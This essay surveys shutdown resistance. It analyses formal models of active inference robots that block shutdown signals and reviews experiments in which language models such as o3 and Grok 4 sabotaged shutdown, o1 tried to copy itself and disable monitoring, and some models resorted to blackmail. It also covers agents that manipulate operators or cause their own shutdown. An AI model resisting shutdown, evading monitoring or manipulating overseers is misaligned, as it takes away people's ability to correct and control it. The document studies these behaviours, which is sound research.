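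The designer might then try to make the robot neutral by giving each of the three outcomes a preference of one third. Complying now scores 1.10 and blocking scores 0.77, so the robot still blocks with probability 0.58. It favors blocking because it can learn something by staying on, whereas it already knows what will happen if it complies.

As with Thorstad's dog, the designer could instead write a separate set of preferences for use after a press, with 0.02 for done, 0.03 for not done and 0.95 for off. Complying then scores 0.05 and blocking scores 3.55, so the robot complies with probability 0.97 and blocks about one press in 34. Doubling the precision would reduce blocking to about one press in a thousand.

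### Three incentives to block

The difference between the two scores separates exactly into three parts. If *s* is the chance that the task succeeds, *c* is the preference for each outcome and *H* is the entropy of the task's result, then

$$G(\text{comply})-G(\text{block})=\underbrace{\ln\frac{c_{\text{not done}}}{c_{\text{off}}}}_{\text{being on}}+\underbrace{s\,\ln\frac{c_{\text{done}}}{c_{\text{not done}}}}_{\text{task}}+\underbrace{H(s)}_{\text{information}}$$

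The part for being on measures how much worse being off is than running and failing. The task part measures how much the robot gains from its chance of success, and the information part measures how much it expects to learn.

| Preferences (done, not done, off) | Being on | Task | Information | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off is worst (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 2.20 | 2.07 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
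| Off is no worse than failure (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 2.60 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Only being on matters (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 3.90 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Flat (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| After a press (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) | −3.46 | −0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The second row describes Russell's coffee robot, which has no special dislike of being off but blocks the signal 95 times in 100 because it can't finish its task otherwise. The robot in the third row doesn't care about the task and has something closer to an intrinsic drive to persist. An observer who saw only one press could hardly tell the two robots apart, but if both had already finished their tasks, the coffee robot would have much less reason to block the signal.

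An ordinary reward maximiser can have incentives to stay on and to do the task if its reward supports them, but it has no separate incentive to gain information. If all three outcomes had the same reward, it would be indifferent, and a softmax version would block shutdown half the time. Some reward maximisers do seek information, either because an engineer has added a curiosity bonus or because they expect to use what they learn to get more reward. An active inference agent seeks it without either reason. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes active inference as putting information gain on the same footing as reward, and notes that expected free energy includes terms from other theories of optimal behaviour, such as the theory of choosing informative experiments. A robot with flat preferences therefore acts only to gain information.

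The information incentive looks small in the table because the robot has little to find out. If blocking led to one of 100 equally likely outcomes, and the robot valued them all and being off equally, the incentive would be ln 100 = 4.61 nats and the robot would block with probability 0.99. The incentive disappears if the robot already knows what will happen. It also disappears if the robot expects its owner to restart it in the morning and show it the result, since it would then learn just as much by complying.

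A strong enough preference for being off outweighs curiosity. When the robot's observations are unambiguous, blocking can't score below −ln(1 − *c*ₒff), however much there is to learn. If the robot has only one way to block, a preference of 0.95 for being off therefore makes the probability of compliance at least 0.95 at precision 1. But softmax gives every plan some probability, so a robot with 19 ways to block, each as good as this limit allows, would comply only half the time. This guarantee also doesn't cover the novelty term that some agents use when they have to learn how their world works.

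The incentive to gain information comes from the choice of scoring rule and doesn't follow from self-evidencing. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) construct a score that they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations, and it discourages exploration. If a score penalized the robot with flat preferences by 0.33 nats for the information instead of rewarding it, the robot would comply with probability 0.58. Millidge and colleagues don't recommend giving up exploration, and they propose another objective that keeps it and has what they consider a clearer justification.

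### When a press improves the score

Giving the robot separate preferences that apply after the shutdown button is pressed makes it comply, but can also give it a reason to cause the press. Suppose nobody has pressed the button and the robot's task succeeds only half the time. Carrying on scores 0.56 under its ordinary preferences, while getting the button pressed and then complying scores 0.05 under the preferences that would then apply. Lower scores are better, so if the robot can choose between these plans, it chooses the second with probability 0.63. It might push the button itself or break a window so that its owner pushes it.

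This is the other failure that a solution to Thornley's problem has to avoid. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some of the dangers of instrumental goals, that an AI shutting itself down would warn people that it had acquired a dangerous capability, and that designers can overcome the risk that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because he doesn't assume that it is undesirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. By his standard, a robot that gives up whenever its task is a coin flip fails only because it isn't pursuing its goals competently.

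If the task succeeds nine times in ten, carrying on scores 0.01, and the robot has a slight reason to prevent a press instead. Carrying on and a press score the same only when the chance of success is about 82 or 98 per cent. Above 98 per cent the robot again does better with a press, which is an odd result when the task almost always succeeds. Certain success scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11, worse than the 0.01 for a 90 per cent chance, because risk measures the distance from a distribution that includes some failure.

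The robot therefore prefers "done" to "not done" but also prefers a 90 per cent chance of "done" to certainty. This breaks a condition of Thornley's theorem about behaviour, which is that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers a higher chance of it. Thornley thinks that any minimally sensible agent would meet this condition. His theorem so doesn't automatically cover active inference agents, but that doesn't make them safer. Suppose a robot gives "off" a preference of 0.3 and divides the rest between "done" and "not done" in the ratio nine to one. The plan it rates best carries a 30 per cent chance of shutdown. If it believes that its owner will press the button with probability 0.9, leaving the button alone scores 0.79 and disabling it scores 0.36, where lower is better. The robot therefore disables the button, because this brings the chance of shutdown closer to the one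 it prefers.

A designer could try to balance the scores. *Utility indifference* describes a correction that makes the best future after a press as valuable as the best future without one. For the robot whose task succeeds half the time, it would add 0.51 to the score of the plan that leads to a press. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this version, whose correction term subtracts the value of the shutdown goal. Active inference adds another problem, because a softmax agent chooses at random between plans with equal scores. If causing the press, preventing it and leaving the button alone all scored the same, the robot would leave the button alone only one time in three. Subtracting 1 nat from the score of each plan that interferes would raise the probability of leaving the button alone to 0.58 at precision 1 and to 0.99 at precision 5.

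Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they never compare a longer life with a shorter one. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small simulated grids, and that the agents did almost as well as possible for each length of life. Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent can collect both available coins only by first extending its life from two steps to five, and it does this only half the time. An active inference agent gives every plan a numerical score, so it can't leave two plans uncompared. An engineer could get a similar effect by having it pick a length at random and then score only the plans of that length.

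### Robots that can't foresee being off

The designer could also leave "off" out of the model. If the robot's actions can't affect the button either, its preferences don't matter, as with MuZero. But suppose a cleaning robot can block the button's signal, and its model contains only "done" and "not done", with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. After restarting on several mornings and finding the floor still dirty, the robot has learned that complying leads to "not done", even though it has no concept of being off. Complying now scores 2.30 and blocking scores 0 (lower is better), so the robot blocks with probability 0.91.

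A short planning horizon can also remove the incentive, as long as blocking takes time to bring any benefit. Suppose blocking the signal takes one step, during which no cleaning gets done, and the task succeeds at the next step with probability 0.9. A robot that rates being off no worse than failure and plans one step ahead scores complying and blocking the same, so it blocks half the time. If it plans two steps ahead, it blocks with probability 0.95. If a fresh task follows at the third step and it plans that far, the probability is above 0.99. With flat preferences and a fresh task at every step from the start, a robot that plans ten steps ahead blocks with probability 0.96, because the information from each task adds up.

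Short-sighted robots are less useful, so engineers have good reason to extend the planning horizon. This is the trade-off between patience and shutdownability in Thornley's theorem. Thornley also doubts that training an agent to dislike touching the button would work, since nobody could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. For example, a designer might give the robot that rates being off worst a single penalty of 6.9 nats for blocking the signal. If blocking takes effect immediately, the robot gains 4.59 nats per step by staying on, so the penalty outweighs one step of further work but not two.

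A robot that plans far enough ahead can still have reason to block shutdown, even if the designer has given it separate preferences for use after the button is pressed. Suppose that blocking for one step resets the button and returns the robot to its ordinary preferences. The robot's penalty is 0.05 nats per step while off, 0.01 per step while running after the reset, and 3.55 in the step when it blocks. Blocking therefore lowers the total penalty only if the robot plans 87 or more steps ahead. The designer could prevent this by making the preferences depend on whether anyone has pressed the button since the last authorised restart, rather than on whether the button is currently down.

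### Claims about the architecture

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, points out in *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* that active inference doesn't specify how far ahead an agent should plan. He suggests that the natural period is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI might have no end. The total expected free energy would then be infinite, but the agent could keep improving its ability to plan further ahead and carry out its plans. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. Leventov concludes that we can equate it with minimising expected free energy. On this view, an agent would pursue instrumental goals in order to gather evidence for its own existence.

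Leventov argues for this informally, without proof. The robot with separate preferences for use after a press is a counterexample to the general claim, since its plan with the lowest expected free energy is to shut down. Long horizons strengthen the incentive to stay on for many sets of preferences, so he is right to pay attention to them. Leventov also finds it far from obvious that active inference agents can be corrigible even in principle. He worries that a capable agent could read about the free-energy principle, come to believe that it is a free-energy minimiser, and put that belief ahead of what its designers wanted. But an agent that minimises free energy by complying could hold the same belief without changing its behaviour. The belief could make the agent resist only if it first changed the agent's preferences.

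*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) matches six instrumental goals to two drives, curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Kapelko assigns resource acquisition to empowerment and self-preservation to both drives. He says he found no instrumental goal "on an empirical level" that active inference couldn't describe, but his evidence is this classification, not an experiment.

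The classification also depends on adding empowerment, which isn't a term in expected free energy. An agent that is off can't influence anything, so an agent that maximises empowerment will tend to avoid being off, much like agents that seek variety. Kapelko also assumes from the start that maintaining its own existence is the fundamental goal of any living system, so it's unsurprising that self-preservation appears in his results. As written, his formula has the agent minimise a sum that includes empowerment, which would make it avoid having control. He presumably intended the opposite sign.

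In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, Buteau (2026) uses proofs and simulations to support a more reassuring claim, that an active inference agent has reason not to rewrite itself rapidly and without limit. To evaluate a rewrite, the agent must use its present model to predict what its altered version would observe. Under assumptions that include limited computing power, Buteau proves that the resulting uncertainty adds a penalty of at least *Cd*² for small changes, where *d* is how far the rewrite changes the agent's perception and *C* is a positive constant. Changes to preferences carry a penalty for a different reason, because the present agent expects the altered one's actions to lead to worse outcomes.

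The uncertainty added by successive rewrites compounds because the agent judges every later version from its original model. With *C* at one half, a rewrite of size 0.1 adds at least 0.005 nats. If the agent plans ten such rewrites in the same direction, one per step, the total is at least 1.9 nats, compared with 0.05 if each added only as much as the first. Buteau simulated small agents with 3 to 12 hidden states and found that uncertainty rose with roughly the square of the distance from the original model, as predicted. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* passed peer review for AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Buteau measured only the added uncertainty, and he leaves open whether an agent choosing among rewrites would avoid those that add the most.

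These results concern self-modification, not shutdown. If a robot knows exactly what being off involves, uncertainty doesn't count against shutting down. But a robot might rewrite itself to remove its shutdown routine. Buteau finds that the restraint on self-modification weakens for a "desperate" agent, whose own model predicts that it won't achieve its preferences. In his simulations, the restraint relaxed by a factor of 100 to 400. A robot that gives being off a preference of 0.01 and has just received a shutdown signal seems to fit that description, so it would be least restrained when its owner most needed it to comply. Buteau considers the relaxation desirable in an aligned agent, which would be responding to a crisis it shared with the people it served.

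Buteau acknowledges that this restraint would also lead a misaligned agent to resist changes towards better alignment, as well as changes for the worse, so correction has to come from outside. If the owner planned to switch the robot off, edit its model and restart it, a robot that scored this plan in the same way would presumably treat its uncertainty about the edited version as a reason not to comply. That would conflict with what Soares and colleagues call corrigibility, which includes letting programmers alter the system.

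Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes an architecture that combines active inference with large language models. The system would write its beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, and preferences would pass down from higher-level agents to lower ones, with human values at the top. Wen claims that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility, but doesn't prove it. The robot that blocks the signal with probability 0.99 is also minimising expected surprise, since being off is the outcome it expects least. Wen reports no experiments. The proposed ones centre on ARC, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles, which doesn't measure whether a system lets people switch it off.

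Readable preferences would still be useful, because an engineer could notice a line such as "stay in operation" and delete it. But deleting that line wouldn't remove every incentive to resist, because Wen's agents rank plans by expected free energy with the information term included. The robot with flat preferences would still block the shutdown signal more often than not, even though the three numbers in its preference file are equal.

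## Whether self-evidencing explains shutdown resistance in language models

Researchers have tried to switch off language models, not active inference robots, and some of the models interfered with the attempt. A language model learns to predict text by lowering its surprisal, so this resistance might look like self-evidencing.

### A predictor with an open loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models are an unusual kind of active inference agent. A language model has a generative model, since it can simulate the text it receives. They compare training, which reduces the language model's prediction error, to perception, with internet text as the sensory input. The language model's outputs are its active states because they change the world. People publish them, carry out plans they contain and feed them into other software, and some of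 the results become text that later models train on.

In 2023, language models mainly lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but a language model got a new round of training only about once a year, and the data included little of what its predecessor had done in use. Kulveit and colleagues described three increasingly tight ways to close this loop. A model's published outputs could enter the next model's training data. Developers could fine-tune later versions (train an existing model further) on conversations with users. Or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

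They expected a closed loop to make models more self-aware, in the sense of having more information about themselves. They compared a language model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and can find out which camera shows them by waving a hand. They also expected models to develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

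*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post with many of the same ideas, describes this drive without attributing any wants to the model. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, so it appears in the next round of training data, and training reinforces the computation that produced it. The world has moved towards the model's predictions, although the model had no such aim. The post also notes that accounts of human active inference usually include "fixed priors", which work like wants, such as the body's fixed expectation of adequate blood sugar. The argument about closing the loop doesn't give a language model a fixed prior about staying on.

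### How far agents have closed the loop

A coding agent in 2026 runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, so the loop between action and perception is closed for as long as the task lasts. But its weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same throughout. If a command fails, the error message is just added to the text from which the model predicts what to write next. Kulveit and colleagues already counted web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of the loop, but they were more interested in whether actions in deployment would influence later training.

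Developers do train models on their own attempts at tasks, through reinforcement learning, but this rewards success whether or not the model predicted it. If a model assigns a 5 per cent probability to solving a problem and then solves it, the reward strengthens whatever led to that unlikely outcome.

People decide what goes into the loop between one generation of models and the next. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. Claude's behaviour thus influenced its later training, but Anthropic chose data that would make the behaviour less likely. This moved the model closer to the company's preferences, rather than moving the world closer to the model's predictions, as in the loop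 that Kulveit and colleagues described.

### Models that predict themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, published in July 2026, argues that we can understand a language model's actions as predictions about itself that come true because the model makes them. It defines an action as a belief that is more likely to be true when the system holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action for someone whose arm carries out such beliefs. A goal is a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the person's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the person considers it unlikely.

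On this account, a model that expects its character to resist shutdown writes that resistance, which confirms the expectation. The post's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that often recognised test scenarios as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. When it took a scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, it might treat bad behaviour as expected, but when it suspected a trap, it avoided misbehaving. The post suggests that Gemini was producing whatever best fitted the scene. That is plausible, but a model that was trying to complete a task and believed nobody could get hurt might behave the same way.

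The argument also doesn't determine which predictions a model will confirm. Suppose one model expects to comply with a shutdown request with probability 0.9, another expects to resist with probability 0.9, and each acts accordingly. The average surprisal of their own behaviour is 0.33 nats in both cases, so they confirm their self-models equally well. Whether such a model resists depends on what it predicts about itself. Similarly, the robot in the earlier example could count as preferring a flat battery if it usually let its battery run down.

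The post acknowledges that its definition doesn't yet cover long-term goals, since future Olympic athletes probably start out thinking a medal is unlikely. It suggests that such goals are biases towards a belief, so strong that other beliefs adjust to fit. In a language model, a sufficiently strong bias towards the belief "I will keep running" would be much like a drive to persist, but we would need evidence that training produces one.

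### What training penalises

Training on text gives a model no direct reason to keep running. The usual measure of error is the average surprisal per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. Every term in the sum concerns a token in the training text. If someone cuts the power halfway through a document, no term penalises the model for the tokens it never reached. A chatbot also routinely stops, ending each reply with a marker that means the reply is over.

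The training text may include stories about machines that refuse to stop. If machines resist in 70 of 100 such stories and comply in the other 30, a language model with no other clues minimizes its average surprisal about the outcome, at 0.61 nats, by giving resistance a probability of 0.7. If it gave resistance a probability of 0.99, the average would rise to 1.39 nats. Training therefore teaches the model how often machines in stories resist. Lowering surprisal in this way increases the evidence for a model of text, and the language model's own existence doesn't enter the calculation.

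Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of resistance. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, it gets nothing when a run stops early. Chin reports that Palisade Research, which ran the best-known shutdown experiments, suggested that training on maths and coding may teach models to work around obstacles in this way. Continuing after the model has answered brings no further reward, so this kind of training would encourage a model to resist shutdown until the task is finished and then stop, which is instrumental self-preservation.

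In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), the enactive cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo applies the argument from precariousness to chatbots. For a chatbot, in the article's words, "what it says has no bearing on what it is." Di Paolo contrasts this with an imaginary robot whose skills weaken if it doesn't use them, but that overheats if it uses them too much. That robot might ask to put a job off until tomorrow.

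### Which self would persist

"Self-preservation" could refer to preserving the weights, a running instance or a character. An instance is the model at work on one conversation or task, and a character is the personality it presents, such as a helpful assistant with a particular name. These can come apart:

| Event | Weights | Running instance | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task ends | Unchanged | Ends | Continues in other conversations |
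| One server loses power | Unchanged on disk | Ends | Continues on other servers |
| Developers train the model further | Change | Old instances may finish their work | May stay much the same |
| A company replaces the model but keeps the file | Unchanged | No new ones start | May continue in the successor |

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, adds that an agent may include more than its weights, such as a shared memory. Even if one copy of the weights were a complete agent, its goals might concern only that copy. In some experiments, Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. *How to Count AIs* takes this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.

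*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) treats the "self" as a role in a prompt. In each of 1,000 cases, 23 models judged whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the newcomer. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of xAI's Grok 4.

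A model could score 100 per cent on this measure by arguing for whichever side it was assigned, with no preference about which system was kept. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as neutral outsiders. These verdicts mostly matched the ones the models gave as the newcomer, so the inconsistency came mainly from their refusing replacement when cast as the old system. This suggests the models weren't advocating equally for both sides, though a model could still be playing the part of an incumbent that resists replacement.

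They then told Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, that the newcomer was a fine-tuned version of the old system. The standard model's rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. The rate for a version trained to reason at length fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but that result is less certain because its baseline varied by about 15 points between runs. In another test with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Any protective bias in Gemini's answers was therefore towards a family of products. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether this preference came from general knowledge about the products or from deliberate training.

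Models may also protect other models. University of California researchers who studied this "peer preservation" suggested that models might be copying the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation would involve a model gathering evidence for its own existence.

### What happened in the shutdown experiments

Palisade's 2025 experiments, which prompted Marshall's comparison with a rabbit, gave models maths problems and warned them of a shutdown. In early trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow itself to be shut down. In a later version, which Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to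 95 per cent of runs. The instruction reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

When Palisade told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the model resisted shutdown 2 per cent of the time according to Thorstad, but about 90 per cent according to Chin. Palisade tried putting its instructions in the user's message and in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which may explain the difference. Chin also reports that Palisade tested a physical robot in December 2025, and that instructions to permit shutdown reduced its resistance but did not eliminate it.

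Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment in which researchers changed the instructions step by step. They ran each condition 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted only immediate compliance as success. A run in which the model first tried to save its answers therefore counted as a failure, although Palisade's study would not have counted it as sabotage.

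| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths task | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| The request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The researchers also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own. They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, but they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

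In the failed runs with an advance instruction, Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. If Gemini took the message that way, it may not have been trying to stay on.

The newest results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and asked seven current models what they would do next. The records covered 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers. With six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, there were 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their authorised operator.

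Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. Without the signature check, most models complied less often. In another test without the check, Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request inside a file or query result that the model read while working. The right response was to carry on with the work.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a hidden request |
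|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests it couldn't verify, but complied with all those it could. Some apparent resistance may therefore be caution about forged commands. That can't explain every case, because 61 per cent of the Terminal-Bench failures in the developers' sessions came after the system had confirmed the signature.

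### Three explanations compared

Models might resist shutdown because they are pursuing a task, because they are imitating stories about machines, or because they are confirming a model of themselves. These explanations make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change the conditions:

| Change | Pursuit of the task | Imitation of stories | Confirmation of a self-model |
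|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Resistance disappears | It falls if the scene seems less like a rebellion | It falls if the model expects itself to obey |
| The request comes after the task | No resistance | Some may remain | Some remains if the model expects itself to stay on |
| Shutdown becomes permanent | Little change, unless the model expected to resume | Resistance rises, as the scene is more dramatic | It rises if the self-model values continuation |
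| The model gets a new self-description but the same task | Little change | Resistance depends on the type of character | Resistance depends on the description |

Google DeepMind's results fit the first explanation best, because resistance disappeared when shutdown took priority and when the task was already finished. Biyani and colleagues also found the least resistance on all three sets of tasks when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. That result is weaker evidence, though, because the message didn't say that the model would stop running, so a model concerned with survival would have had little reason to resist.

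The models' stated reasons also often concern the task. In 26 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent said that the task came first, and in another 8 per cent it claimed that the work was nearly done. A separate AI model sorted these explanations, and Biyani and colleagues caution that they don't establish the agents' real motives. On SWE-bench, the agents gave no explanation in just over half the failures.

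Evidence about whether higher stakes increase resistance is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect, but the model already complied 100 per cent of the time, and such a clear instruction could have masked a small preference for survival. Palisade's warning that models would never run again increased resistance. Imitation or a self-model could explain this, but so could a tendency to finish the task, since a model that expects to run again might plan to finish it later.

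The best evidence for imitation comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The scores cover misaligned behaviour in general, so we can't tell from them how much of the resistance to shutdown comes from stories. Anthropic's reduction in blackmail is also consistent with imitation, but its training combined stories with principles, and either could have helped.

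The main way to test the third explanation is to change a model's description of itself. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites an experiment in which an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. If the assistant were only pursuing its task, we wouldn't expect such a large effect. Imitation could explain it, because a different description may lead the model to imitate a different kind of character.

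*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to separating imitation from a self-model. The researchers fine-tuned models on two versions of the same kind of answer. Both recommended keeping the model in operation and mentioned practical losses, such as unfinished work, but only one gave the model a personal stake in continuing. That version produced the strongest self-preservation in later conversations about shutdown or replacement. In one of these, a model playing a university help-desk assistant argued clearly for staying on, but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Since both versions included the practical arguments, the personal stake seems to have strengthened the self-preservation. But the researchers deliberately put that stake into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training creates one.

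Pursuit of the task therefore explains most of the resistance in the maths experiments, and self-descriptions may add to it. The self-model explanation is the closest of the three to self-evidencing, but the model confirms a description of a character. If that character is an assistant that stops when asked, the model confirms the description by stopping.

### How worried to be

Quanta Magazine objects to the way some people present these experiments. Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and said that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traces such stories to an Apollo Research experiment, and the transcripts show that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of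 Apollo's tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the forceful instructions, it still tried to disable monitoring in less than 1 per cent of tests, so the instructions explain most of the behaviour but not all of it.

When Quanta questioned him, Hinton resorted to the argument for instrumental self-preservation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that people don't work this way, since someone fetching a coffee doesn't first try to make sure nobody can stop them. She is right that intelligence doesn't require single-minded pursuit of a goal, but o3 and Grok 4 did work around a shutdown just to finish some maths problems.

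Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and has warned against giving AI systems rights that could prevent people from switching them off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) partly supports him, judging the evidence for self-preservation to be consistent but weak. One of the two studies it considers is Anthropic's blackmail experiment on 16 models. The scenario made harmful action the only way for the models to preserve their goals, and some models justified their actions by the company's interests rather than their own.

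Resistance can be dangerous even if a model has no desire to survive, as Marshall warned. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already following the reasoning that worries people, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with some task. One of the investigators replied that a model can recognize that shutdown would stop it from doing a particular task, even if it has no general tendency to preserve itself, and that this was enough to explain their results. The commenter expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Mitchell doubts that models want anything, but thinks that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm merely by playing a role.

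The low failure rates Biyani and colleagues found are reassuring about how current models respond to a verified request to stop. Their test doesn't cover what a model might do before the request, and they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant.
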